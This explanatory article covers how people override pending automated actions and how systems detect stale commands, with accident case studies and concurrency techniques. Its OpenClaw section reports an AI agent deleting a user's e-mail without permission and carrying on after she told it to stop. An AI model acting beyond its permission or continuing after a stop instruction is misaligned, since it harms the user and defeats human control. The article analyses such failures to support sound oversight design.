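# Human Override of Pending Automated Actions, and When Newer Events Should Cancel Them

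## What is a pending automated action, and what does it mean to override it?

A pending automated action is one that software has proposed, a person or rule has approved, or a scheduler has queued, but that has not yet taken effect. For example, an e-mail assistant may have a message waiting to go out at nine tomorrow, or a claims system may hold an approved payment that has not left the bank. The effect is the change the action makes outside the system that ordered it, such as the delivery of the message or the arrival of money in another account.

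A person overrides a pending action by cancelling, replacing or forbidding it before it takes effect. Sometimes this means pressing the right button in time. More often, people change the situation without knowing that an action is pending, and the automation chose that action for the earlier situation.

A hypothetical building has two chillers, the machines that cool the water for its air conditioning. At 14:00 an AI service that manages energy use detects that both are running, calculates that one is enough, and queues the command "switch off chiller B at 14:10". At 14:05 a technician takes chiller A out of service by hand. At 14:10 the command goes out and the building has no cooling. No component malfunctioned, but the command, which was correct when it was queued, became wrong once chiller A was out of service.

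*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure the execution gap. In the paper's example, a planner built on a language model decides to restart a conveyor at a factory station. While the command waits, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed when it arrives, but the line is no longer in the state the planner assumed.

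### The stages of one action

At 14:00 the chiller command is only a proposal. Anyone who reviews it can decline it, or a rule can block it, such as one against any plan that leaves no chiller running. This plan would pass that rule at 14:00.

Approval then comes from a person or from a standing rule that lets the service make such changes alone. Some recent designs for AI agents separate this approval from permission to act. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the approval, a recorded decision that the action may go ahead, from the allowance, the controller's current permission to carry it out. The allowance can lapse while the approval stays on record. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer around agents, a person's "yes" only updates the recorded state, and the system then evaluates the action again. Anyone with authority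 to stop the whole agent can also end a pending request. Under *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, stopping an agent while its request awaits a human answer closes the request with a "stopped" error instead of a "denied" one, because the answer no longer matters.

Until 14:10 the command sits in a queue, where anyone with access to the queue can cancel it most easily. According to the documentation of Python's *concurrent.futures*, a standard module for running work in the background, an attempt to cancel a call succeeds if the call has not started and returns "False" if it is running or finished. Celery, a task queue that spreads work over many machines, has a similar rule. According to its *Workers Guide*, a revoke request makes the worker processes skip a task, but by default it does not stop a task that has already begun. Administrators can add an option that kills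 the process running the task. The guide reserves this option for stuck tasks, because the process may have started a different task by the time the signal arrives.

The scheduler then dispatches the command to the building's controller. After that, deleting the queue entry no longer stops the command. The command is in flight, meaning the scheduler has not yet received confirmation that it took effect or failed. The scheduler can send a recall, but this works only if the controller accepts recalls and the recall arrives in time. Otherwise, only the controller can stop the command. D'Agati and colleagues separate a command's release from its effect in their model for this reason. A controller that has the current state can still reject a command in the same cycle in which it would have carried it out.

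The last stage begins at the commit point, after which the system that ordered the action can no longer withdraw it. For software tools, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places this point at the hand-off of an e-mail for delivery or at the request that captures a payment. The commit point depends as much on the link between the scheduler and the controller as on the action. If the building's controller accepts recalls, the scheduler can withdraw the command until the controller starts the shutdown. If it does not, the commit point is dispatch, even though chiller B runs for another second or two and the controller could in principle still refuse. After the commit point, a person can order a restart, which offsets the shutdown but does not recover the lost minutes of cooling.

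### Overriding, rejecting and undoing

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A separate item requires that they be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. The Act does not tie the verbs "disregard", "override" and "reverse" to stages of an action, but they match those stages rather well.

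A person can simply disregard a recommendation, but has to override a pending action to stop it, because a pending action goes ahead if nobody responds. If the AI service only recommends switching off chiller B and nobody answers, B keeps running, but if the service has already queued the command, B stops. An override therefore has a deadline, unlike the rejection of a recommendation, and the person has to find out about the pending action before that deadline.

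Reversal applies only to effects that already exist. Bhadane and colleagues list rollback separately from their other responses because, they argue, undoing an effect is not a stronger way of refusing a proposal. They tested their controller by replaying 42 hand-written cases, in which later changes invalidated 15 approvals. The controller held 14 of the affected actions before dispatch. In the remaining case, the facts changed after a valid dispatch but before the external effect was complete, so compensation was the only option left. The same team wrote the cases and the rules, so the counts illustrate the two kinds of outcome but don't show how common either is.

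A stop button acts on the system rather than on any particular output. Whether it also affects commands the system has already sent depends on its design.

### Governing state

An action's governing state is the facts, rules, permissions and operating mode on which its correctness depends. For example, the command "switch off chiller B" was correct only while chiller A was running, even though the command does not mention A. An action is stale if its governing state has since changed.

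Some governing states include only a few conditions. D'Agati and colleagues list two for the conveyor restart: the line is in run mode and the gripper is open. A sensor elsewhere in the plant can report new values without affecting the decision. Business decisions tend to depend on more conditions. Bhadane and colleagues use the example of an agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without senior review. For such a payout, the relevant record includes the amount, the limit, the approver's authority, the version of the policy in force and any deadlines. Some conditions require that something be absent. Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, a test environment for language agents, gives actions both premises that must hold and impediments that must not be present, such as an active safety constraint.

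Software can monitor only the conditions that someone has written down, which is probably the weakest point of the whole idea. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge that if a command omits the condition that matters, the software checks only the ones it declares. For example, the AI service might have declared "chiller B is running", which stays true until the command does its damage. Their partial remedy is to let the plant's operator attach compulsory conditions to every command of a given type, but someone still has to think of those conditions.

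### Cancellations, holds and changes of fact

People often use "override" loosely for three events that call for different responses.

A person may cancel a specific action by naming it, as with Celery's revoke command when it is given a task's identifier. This leaves everything else in the queue alone, but the person has to know that the action exists and which one it is, and ordinary users rarely refer to actions by identifier. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the messages that people send to a web-browsing agent mid-task into additions, revisions and retractions of their original request. None of these names a pending click or form submission, so the agent has to work out which of its planned steps the message affects. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested on additions, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. That figure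 reflects the difficulty of the websites as well as of the interruption, and newer models have since appeared.

A person may instead change the mode or place a hold. Someone who switches a plant from automatic to manual doesn't name any action to cancel, but the sensible reading is that none of the plant's pending automated commands should run, including ones the person doesn't know about. Under a hold, automation must not act on something until somebody releases the hold. SchedMD, the company behind the Slurm scheduler for computing clusters, documents a hold that keeps a waiting job from starting and can cover all jobs with the same name. Who may release the hold depends on whether an administrator or an ordinary user placed it. A hold can't stop a job that has already started, according to Purdue University's *Holding a Job*.

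Holds on automated actions also exist in physical equipment, such as the reclosers used in electricity networks. A recloser is a switch on a power line that opens when there is a fault and then closes again by itself. ABB describes a "hot line tag" for its recloser control that blocks closing from every source, including the front-panel button, until the source that set the tag removes it. The tag does not open the line or prevent anyone else from opening it, so a hold can block one change while still allowing the opposite one.

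Finally, the facts may change without anyone issuing a command. Suppose the claims agent approves $4,800, and before payment a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which needs senior review. Or suppose an assistant has scheduled a suggestion about a job interview, and the user mentions that the interview is off. Under the design in *Proactive AI* (2026), the system must handle the remark and the due suggestion together, and cancel the suggestion. Invalidation means withdrawing a pending action's permission to run because its governing state has changed. In these cases, some part of the system has to connect the change to the pending action, because no person has done so.

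The distinction also determines what can let an action resume. In Abouzahra's environment, correcting a piece of evidence lets an action resume if that evidence was the only thing blocking it. The correction cannot restore a revoked permission or lift a stop. A change should also affect only the actions that depend on it. If one action needs fact p, a second needs either p or q, and a third needs neither, then losing p should withdraw only the first. Abouzahra tested three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 350 such scenarios, under three different prompts. When the rules called for withdrawing an action, the models did so at most 6% of the time. This is evidence that general language ability does not automatically bring this skill, but the scenarios are synthetic and the study includes no frontier model, so it provides little evidence about today's strongest agents.

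### What each would have done for the chillers

If the technician had seen the queue at 14:05 and cancelled the command, chiller B would have kept running at 14:10. But he was at a machine, not at the scheduler's screen, and had no particular reason to think about chiller B. Cancelling would also have stopped only that one command. If the AI service was still using information from 14:00, it could have queued the same shutdown again at 14:15.

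With invalidation, he would not have had to do anything. The system would have recorded at 14:00 that the plan depended on chiller A running. When A's status changed at 14:05, the command would no longer have been permitted, so the scheduler would not have sent it at 14:10. The approval would still be on record. This works only if the system has recorded the dependency and receives A's new status before dispatch, which may not happen when someone turns a switch by hand.

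A hold that kept automation from stopping chiller B, or a hold on the whole cooling plant, would have protected the building by blocking the 14:10 command and any later copy of it. A hold on chiller A, the obvious one to tag because it is under repair, keeps A from starting while the technician works on it but does not block a command sent to B. Any hold stays active after it is no longer needed, until someone remembers to release it. It can also mislead people. AVEVA's *Set a Tag to Control Inhibit Mode*, from the manual of an industrial control product, warns that if the screen does not show that a block is active, an operator may believe he has carried out a control operation that never happened.

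### Why delay, parallel work and several controllers make this hard

Every stage takes time, and the governing state can change during any of them. In the conveyor example, the language model needs about a second to decide, and waiting for a human confirmation adds more time. Checking the state again just before release leaves less time for an unnoticed change, but some remains. When D'Agati and colleagues ran such a check against a copy of the plant's state, it missed pauses that arrived between a few and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. The effects of a command can also be delayed. In process plants, most of the response to a control action can take many minutes or hours to appear, according to a survey of supervisory control from the National Academies Press, so an operator who looks at the temperatures may see no sign of a command that committed some time ago.

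When an AI agent runs tasks in parallel, a stop may not halt all of them. Khan lists what operators expect the controls in agent software to guarantee, based on the controls' names and documentation: no action that needs approval runs while the decision is pending, a rejected action never runs, resuming does not repeat an action, and no further action takes effect after a cancellation or timeout. In all five of the frameworks he tested that ask for approval before acting, a pause could stop one branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead.

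When a system has several controllers, each has its own queue, clock and copy of the others' state. The chillers may take commands from the AI service, the building's controller and a hand switch on the machine, and an instruction given to one of these does not apply to the others. VTScada's *Control Locks* page describes a lock in the operator software that stops every user of that software from controlling the equipment, whatever their privileges, but does not affect physical switches or other routes to the same equipment. A cancellation must also reach every place where the action could start. Celery broadcasts each revocation to all its workers, which by default keep the list of revoked tasks in memory. If all the workers restart at once, the list is lost and a revoked task still in the queue can run.

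## What has happened when automation carried on after a person intervened?

Accident investigators, researchers, engineers and users have described five cases in which automation carried on after people intervened. A radiation therapist corrected a typing error, two airline crews worked their controls against the automation, a team of engineers switched a program off, and a user sent an AI agent messages telling it to stop. All of them acted before most of the harm happened, so inattention doesn't explain the outcomes.

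### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode, and the strong beam was safe only with the X-ray equipment in place. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses.

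Two of these happened three weeks apart at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays where the prescription called for "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor back up to correct the letter, pressed Return through the other entries and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed 180 rads, so she pressed the key to continue and the beam fired again. The actual dose was later estimated at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The patient died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

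The pending action was the machine's set-up, which began when the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen. As Leveson and Turner reconstruct it, a set-up routine read the mode and energy, looked up the matching beam settings, and began adjusting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. The programmers had foreseen that an operator might edit the prescription during this time. The subroutine that timed the delay for each magnet also checked for edits, but only while a particular flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first pass. It made several passes because there were several magnets, and the later ones didn't check for edits. An operator could therefore correct the prescription and return to the bottom line before the eight seconds were up, and the set-up routine would finish with the old values.

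The separate program that positioned the turntable did read the corrected letter. The turntable was therefore in the electron position while the beam was at X-ray strength, and no part of the software compared the two. The screen displayed the corrected prescription, so the operator had no reason to doubt that her change had worked.

The error depended on typing speed, which made it hard to find. The clinic's physicist and the operator reproduced it only after practising the entries until they could make them fast. The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce it until the physicist told them about the speed. The manufacturer's first remedy was to have clinics remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error, but it had independent hardware that shut off the beam, so the error led to blown fuses rather than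 injuries.

Only the two Tyler accidents clearly resulted from this error. Leveson and Turner attribute the last of the six, in Yakima, Washington, to a different error, in which a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, causing the software to skip a safety check. The causes of the earlier accidents are less certain. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Dror Feitelson traces all six to race conditions (errors that depend on the relative timing of programs running at once) in reading the operator's input, which is more than the evidence supports. Nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, and only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software.

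### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994 the co-pilot of an Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the "go lever", which puts the aircraft's guidance and engines into go-around mode to abandon the landing and climb. He pushed the yoke forward to descend back to the approach path. The crew then engaged the autopilot while the guidance was still in go-around mode. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the autopilot drove the stabilizer towards its nose-up limit to compensate for the co-pilot's manual input.

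The co-pilot and the autopilot were moving different parts of the tail. The yoke moves the elevator, a hinged flap along the back edge. The autopilot was adjusting the stabilizer, the whole horizontal surface, which has much more effect. In go-around mode the autopilot was set to climb, so it treated the co-pilot's push on the yoke as a disturbance to cancel out, and his push made the aircraft more dangerous than if he had let go. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) found that the stabilizer moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up in about 20 seconds.

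The crew disconnected the autopilot about 30 seconds after engaging it. This stopped its commands, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilot had put it. Automatic stall protection then raised the thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and decided to go around after all. The aircraft pitched up past 50 degrees, stalled and hit the ground about 100 seconds after the co-pilot had touched the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 7 survived, according to a letter from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, to the regulator (1994).

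On this aircraft, pushing on the yoke did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. Ten months before the crash, Airbus had recommended a modification that would have made a firm push disconnect it above 400 feet. Airbus did not present the change as urgent, and China Airlines had not yet installed it. The captain told the co-pilot that he was in go-around mode, but the crew did not get out of it. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators blamed pilot error, the airline's training and the design of the flight-control computer. The crew could have pressed the disconnect button much earlier. But a pilot pushes the yoke to lower the nose, and he could not tell from the yoke itself that the autopilot would oppose the push in this mode.

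### Lion Air 610

The pilots of Lion Air 610 had a control that interrupted the automation, but only for a few seconds each time.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the stabilizer nose-down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, one such sensor on a Lion Air jet leaving Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS used only that sensor. According to Indonesia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), a single activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over roughly ten seconds. A pilot could stop the movement and reverse it with the trim switch on the yoke. If the sensor still indicated too steep an angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

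So the trim switch cancelled one movement at a time without removing the cause. MCAS first activated about five minutes into the flight, and AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, counted 26 activations in all. Fortune (2018), writing before the final report, said the trim had moved more than 30 times. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Fortune counted trim movements rather than activations. The captain repeatedly countered the nose-down movements, then handed the controls to the first officer, who used shorter trim inputs. In roughly the last 30 seconds, the pilots no longer offset the nose-down trim. All 189 people on board died, 181 passengers and 8 crew according to World of Aviation (2019).

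The pilots were also pulling back on the yoke. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard enough stops automatic trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Boeing had also not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

Two switches between the pilots provide a lasting override. They disconnect the electric trim motor, and the crew then trims by turning a wheel by hand. The same aircraft had behaved the same way on its flight from Denpasar the evening before, and that captain used the switches. He turned the electric trim back on once, but the problem returned, so he switched it off again for the rest of the flight, which landed safely at Jakarta. The crew the next day faced much the same fault but kept reversing the automation's actions instead of disconnecting the motor.

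Boeing had expected crews to respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, and its simulator tests never included repeated activations, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The safety case therefore covered one unwanted movement followed by one correction, but a sensor that stayed wrong would keep triggering MCAS. The revised software, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and activates MCAS only once for each steep-angle event. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including the wrongly calibrated sensor and gaps in the airline's maintenance records, so the repeated activation was necessary for this accident but does not fully explain it.

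### Reddit's autoscaler

In August 2016, Reddit's engineers were moving ZooKeeper, which tracked the site's servers and their health, to new infrastructure. The autoscaler, a separate program, used ZooKeeper's records to decide how many servers to run. Partly moved records would have given it wrong information, so the engineers switched it off by hand before they began.

Reddit also used a package manager, software that keeps every machine's configuration in line with a central record. That record listed the autoscaler as on. The package manager detected a manual change that didn't match and reverted it. The autoscaler started, read the partly moved data, and terminated many of the application and caching servers "in 16 seconds", according to the company's post, quoted in BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*.

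The site was down for about 90 minutes and slow for about another 90, according to Educative's *Outage Amplification*. It was slow because the caches were empty after the restart. The Register (2016) wrote that the engineers had switched off ZooKeeper and that the package manager had turned it back on. BYU-SE's summary names the autoscaler instead, which fits the company's description of what then deleted the servers. BYU-SE also dates the outage to 2017, but The Register reported on it in August 2016, five days after it happened.

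The package manager worked as intended. Companies install such software to correct mistaken manual edits, and it cannot distinguish those from deliberate ones. The engineers needed a hold that also applied to the package manager. They could have created one by changing the central record instead of the running machine. Once the autoscaler was back on, nobody could have stepped in during those 16 seconds, so the outcome depended entirely on whether the earlier override lasted.

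### The OpenClaw inbox

The most recent case injured nobody, and the evidence for it is much weaker. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that her agent had started deleting her e-mail and that she could not stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot. No independent party has published logs, and TechCrunch said it could not verify what happened to her inbox (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*).

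The agent began deleting without permission, and then carried on after she told it to stop. These two failures probably had different causes, though press accounts tend to merge them.

Yue had asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). She said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limit, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. TechCrunch suggests that the model may have fallen back on its instructions from the test inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she added this one, so it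 may have extended that job to the new inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed something.

None of this explains the second failure well, because compaction summarises older messages and her stop messages were new. According to Willison's description of the screenshot, she asked the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

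OpenClaw's documentation from the month before, which survives in a copy as OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), suggests a likely reason. The software allowed only one active run per conversation, and by default it collected any messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together after the run ended. An ordinary message telling it to stop would therefore have waited until the task it was meant to interrupt had ended.

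A few messages could skip the queue and abort the run. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the list before and after a code change. The old list contained the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The software ignored capitalisation but required the whole message to match, so "STOP" alone would have aborted the run, while "STOP OPENCLAW" and her other two messages would not. The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", but its tests confirmed that "do not do that" still had no effect. A test release added that phrase within about a day of the news, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026).

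The wording and timing suggest that the developers were responding to Yue's screenshot, but the notes don't mention her, and nobody has said publicly which version or queue setting she used. Under a different setting, "steer", her messages would have reached the model after the next tool call. The model would then have carried on after receiving the instruction to stop, which would be a much more worrying finding about the model. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, describes the agent as ignoring her commands. Under the documented defaults, it is more likely that the model had not yet received them.

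Even a recognised phrase might not have stopped the deletions. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages among the phrases that abort a run, but it gives a separate command for killing background processes the agent has started. If the deletion loop was one of those processes, it could have continued after the run was aborted. OpenClaw has also since changed its default, so messages sent during a run now reach the model before its next decision, although tools already running still finish, according to *Command queue*.

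The size of the loss is unknown. TechBriefly's headline figure is 200 e-mails, the OECD summary gives "hundreds", and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* gives thousands. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" e-mails. One command in the screenshot refers to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so even an accurate count of deletions would not show how many e-mails she lost permanently.

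### Four ways an override fails

These cases show how overrides fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because failures get written up and successful overrides rarely do. The public knows about the captain who switched off the trim on the flight from Denpasar mainly because the same aircraft crashed the next morning.

**The intervention never reaches the executor**, the component carrying out the action. This is most likely what happened to Yue's stop messages, which were probably queued behind the deletions. China Airlines 140 fits less neatly, because the co-pilot's push did reach the elevator, but the autopilot in go-around mode could not register it as an instruction to disengage. The same failure occurs when a pause in an agent framework does not reach a parallel branch.

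**The executor works from data it read earlier.** The Therac-25 operator's correction was on the screen and in the machine's memory, but the set-up routine finished with the values it had fetched before she made it. Resending the correction would not have helped unless the routine also reread it. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in the AWS outage of October 2025, when a delayed process overwrote a newer plan with an older one.

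**The automation reissues its command.** The Lion Air pilots stopped MCAS many times with the trim switch, but it started again each time because the sensor reading that triggered it had not changed. MCAS had no rule against starting again. China Airlines 140 belongs in a different category because it needed a different remedy. Its autopilot also kept trimming nose-up, but an autopilot that disconnected when the pilot pushed the control column would probably have saved the aircraft.

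**A second automated system undoes the override.** Reddit's engineers stopped the right program, the autoscaler, and it stayed off until the package manager restored the old setting. Testing the off switch on its own would not have revealed this problem, because the switch worked. The outage also happened because the autoscaler deleted servers based on records that had been only partly moved. If it had refused to act on incomplete data, or to delete so many servers at once, turning it back on might have done little harm.

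## How can a system tell that a queued command is out of date?

A queued command has to carry extra information for a system to tell that it is out of date, such as an expiry time or a version number for the state it was based on. "Switch off chiller B" is the same instruction at 14:10 as at 14:00, so a controller that receives only those words has nothing to compare with the current state of the plant. Database designers developed most of these checks to stop programs from overwriting each other's data, and they also work for a person's override.

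### Version numbers and compare-and-swap

The simplest check attaches a counter to a piece of data and raises it at every change. A program that wants to change the data reads the value and the counter together, works out a new value, and sends it back with the counter it read:

```
read the value and its version        (say, version 7)
work out a new value

in one indivisible step:
    if the stored version is still 7:
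        store the new value
        set the version to 8
    else:
        refuse
```

In a compare-and-swap, the system compares the version number a program read with the current one and writes the program's change only if they match. The operation is indivisible, which means that no other program can change the data between the comparison and the write. If two programs both read version 7, the first to write raises the version to 8, and the system rejects the second write. Without the version number, the second write would erase the first without causing an error.

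*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how a Google system can reject out-of-date writes. Chubby stores small files that many programs share, and each file has a generation number that increases whenever a program writes to it. A program can send the generation number it last read along with the new contents, and Chubby makes the change only if that number is still current.

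In the chiller example, the AI service could read the plant's status at 14:00 and include its version number, 7, in the command. When the technician takes chiller A out of service at 14:05, the status becomes version 8. At 14:10 the controller compares the two numbers and, because they differ, leaves chiller B running. This works only if one version number covers the whole plant. If each chiller had its own, B's number would not have changed, and the controller would stop B.

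### Checking everything a decision relied on

A single number for the whole plant has the opposite fault, because any change, even to an irrelevant thermometer, would block every waiting command. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) describes a more selective check. Databases at the time mostly used locks, which make one transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) wait until another has finished. Kung and Robinson let transactions run without locks, on the optimistic assumption that they would rarely conflict, and checked for conflicts at the end.

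Each transaction has up to three phases. In the read phase it reads whatever it likes but makes its changes only to private copies. In the validation phase the system looks for conflicts. If there are none, the write phase makes the private copies public. In simplified form:

```
at the start:
    first = number of the last completed transaction
    keep a list of everything this transaction reads

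at the end, in one indivisible step:
    last = number of the last completed transaction
    for each transaction from first + 1 to last:
        if it wrote anything on this transaction's list:
            discard the private copies and start again
    make the private copies public
    give this transaction the number last + 1
```

This helps in the chiller example, where a command that names only chiller B depends on chiller A. If the AI service read A's status before deciding, A is on the list, even if no programmer declared it as a condition. But the list leaves out anything the service didn't read, and it includes anything the service read without using. An agent that reads a hundred sensors before each decision would have many of its commands refused unnecessarily.

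The optimism is justified only if conflicts are rare. Kung and Robinson calculated that, in a database index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, the chance that one insertion would force a concurrent one to restart was below 0.0007. That figure doesn't apply to an e-mail that an assistant has queued until tomorrow morning, because far more can change overnight than during a database insertion.

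The system can keep only a limited history of past writes, so a transaction may be too old to check against everything that has happened since. Kung and Robinson have such a transaction fail validation, which is also the sensible default for a pending action whose basis nobody can confirm. If a transaction keeps failing, they restart it and block all other writes until it finishes. That would be a bad idea for an automated command that keeps failing because a person keeps intervening, since it would lock the person out.

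### The same check on the web

*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), the current HTTP specification by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines a standard form of this check for web software. A server can label each version of a document with a tag, called an ETag, and a client sends that tag back in an If-Match field when it tries to update the document. If the document has changed, the tags differ and the server answers with error 412, "Precondition Failed". A sample request in *412 Precondition Failed* updates an article only if its tag is still "1345-12315". The check is meant to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client overwrites another's work, according to an earlier version of the standard, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* by Fielding and Reschke (2014).

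According to http.dev's *If-Match*, a client whose request is refused should fetch the document again, reapply its change to the current version and submit that with the new tag, because repeating the old request will fail every time. If the client only attached the new tag to the old request, the server would accept it, but this would defeat the purpose of the check. An AI service that gets a 412 for "switch off chiller B" therefore needs to decide again whether to switch off chiller B.

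A client also can't assume that the server performs the check. Under RFC 9110, a server "MUST evaluate the If-Match condition" before it acts on a request. On the working group's mailing list, one engineer asked Thomson (2025) whether this meant "must, if the server decides to handle If-Match". According to a message quoted by Strauss (2025), requirements about such a field come with an implicit "if you support and implement this field". The engineer objected that the standard allows recipients to ignore new fields only where that is safe, and ignoring If-Match hardly seems safe. Under either reading, a server that ignores the field will carry out an outdated command and report success. A team that relies on If-Match should therefore send a deliberately old tag and confirm that the server returns a 412.

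### Why the executor has to check as it writes

Having the sender check that a command is still current before sending it is not a reliable safeguard. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains why, using the example of a program that updates a shared file.

The program first obtains a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it. Leases exist because a program that crashed while holding an ordinary lock could block all other programs forever. Suppose client 1 obtains the lease and then pauses, perhaps while its programming language clears unused memory. The lease expires, and client 2 obtains it and writes to the file. Client 1 then resumes, with no indication that time has passed, and overwrites client 2's work.

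Checking the lease again just before the write doesn't fix this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. Faster software wouldn't fix it either, because the network can delay the request after it has left the client. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. He also says that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

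His solution is a fencing token, a number that the lock service raises each time it grants the lease. Client 1 gets 33 and client 2 gets 34, and both include their number with every write. When client 1's late write arrives with 33, the storage server has already accepted a write with 34, so it rejects client 1's. The pause no longer matters because the storage server checks the number as part of the write. The project behind etcd, a data store that other programs use for coordination, publishes two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease fault and this fix.

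The same reasoning applies to the test by D'Agati and colleagues, in which a check just before release missed pauses that arrived shortly afterwards. A check by the sender shortens the time during which a pause can be missed, but the executor must do its own check to eliminate that gap.

Google had for years used numbered locks to detect out-of-date commands. Burrows gives the example of a program that obtains a lock from Chubby, Google's lock service, and then writes to an existing file server. The program sends a count of how many times the lock has changed hands with the write, and the file server needs one extra "if" statement to reject a write whose count is too low. Chubby also offers a fuller version called a sequencer, a short string containing the lock's name, mode and number. A server that receives a sequencer can check it against Chubby's records or against the most recent sequencer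 it has seen.

The choice between those two comparisons matters when the outdated command arrives first. In Kleppmann's example, the storage server first received token 34 with client 2's write. If client 1's late write had arrived before that, a server that compared only with the highest number seen so far would have accepted it. That may be tolerable when client 2 is about to write anyway, but it is a serious gap when client 2 is a person who has taken control to keep anything from happening.

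### Taking control by raising an epoch

An epoch is a number that increases at each change of control or mode. Chubby uses one when its main server fails and another takes over. Burrows writes that the new server first picks a new epoch number, which clients must include with every request, and then rejects any request with an older number. A very old message meant for the previous server therefore has no effect, even if the new server runs on the same machine.

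A manual override can work the same way. Suppose the cooling plant's controller stores an epoch, currently 12, and the AI service copies that number into each command it queues:

```
when a person switches to manual or back to automatic:
    in one indivisible step:
        epoch = epoch + 1
        mode = the new mode

when a command arrives:
    in one indivisible step:
        if the command's epoch is older than the current epoch:
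            refuse
        if the command is automated and mode is manual:
            refuse
        carry it out
```

When the technician switches the plant to manual at 14:05, the epoch becomes 13. The 14:10 command carries epoch 12, so the controller rejects it, whether it was in the scheduler's queue, in a second queue or already on the network. Nobody had to know that the command existed. Unlike a cancellation, a new epoch has to reach only the executor.

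The new epoch number does have to reach the controller that executes the commands, however. If the technician's action raised the number only in the scheduler's database, the controller would go on accepting epoch 12. Kleppmann's storage server received the new number from later traffic, but a person who takes control may send no commands, in which case the controller wouldn't receive it that way.

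The epoch attached to a command also has to be the one that was current when the AI service made the decision. If the scheduler adds the epoch only when it dispatches a command, the 14:00 shutdown goes out at 14:10 with the epoch current at 14:10. The controller would still refuse it while the plant was in manual mode, but would accept it if the technician had already returned the plant to automatic. The AI service also has to read the epoch before it reads the plant's state. If it reads the state first, the technician could intervene between the two readings, and the command would carry the new epoch despite being based on the plant's state before the intervention.

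The controller must also store the epoch where it will survive a power cut. If the epoch restarted from zero, every old command would look new. Burrows similarly notes that servers managing their own short-lived locks need a counter that only increases and survives a restart.

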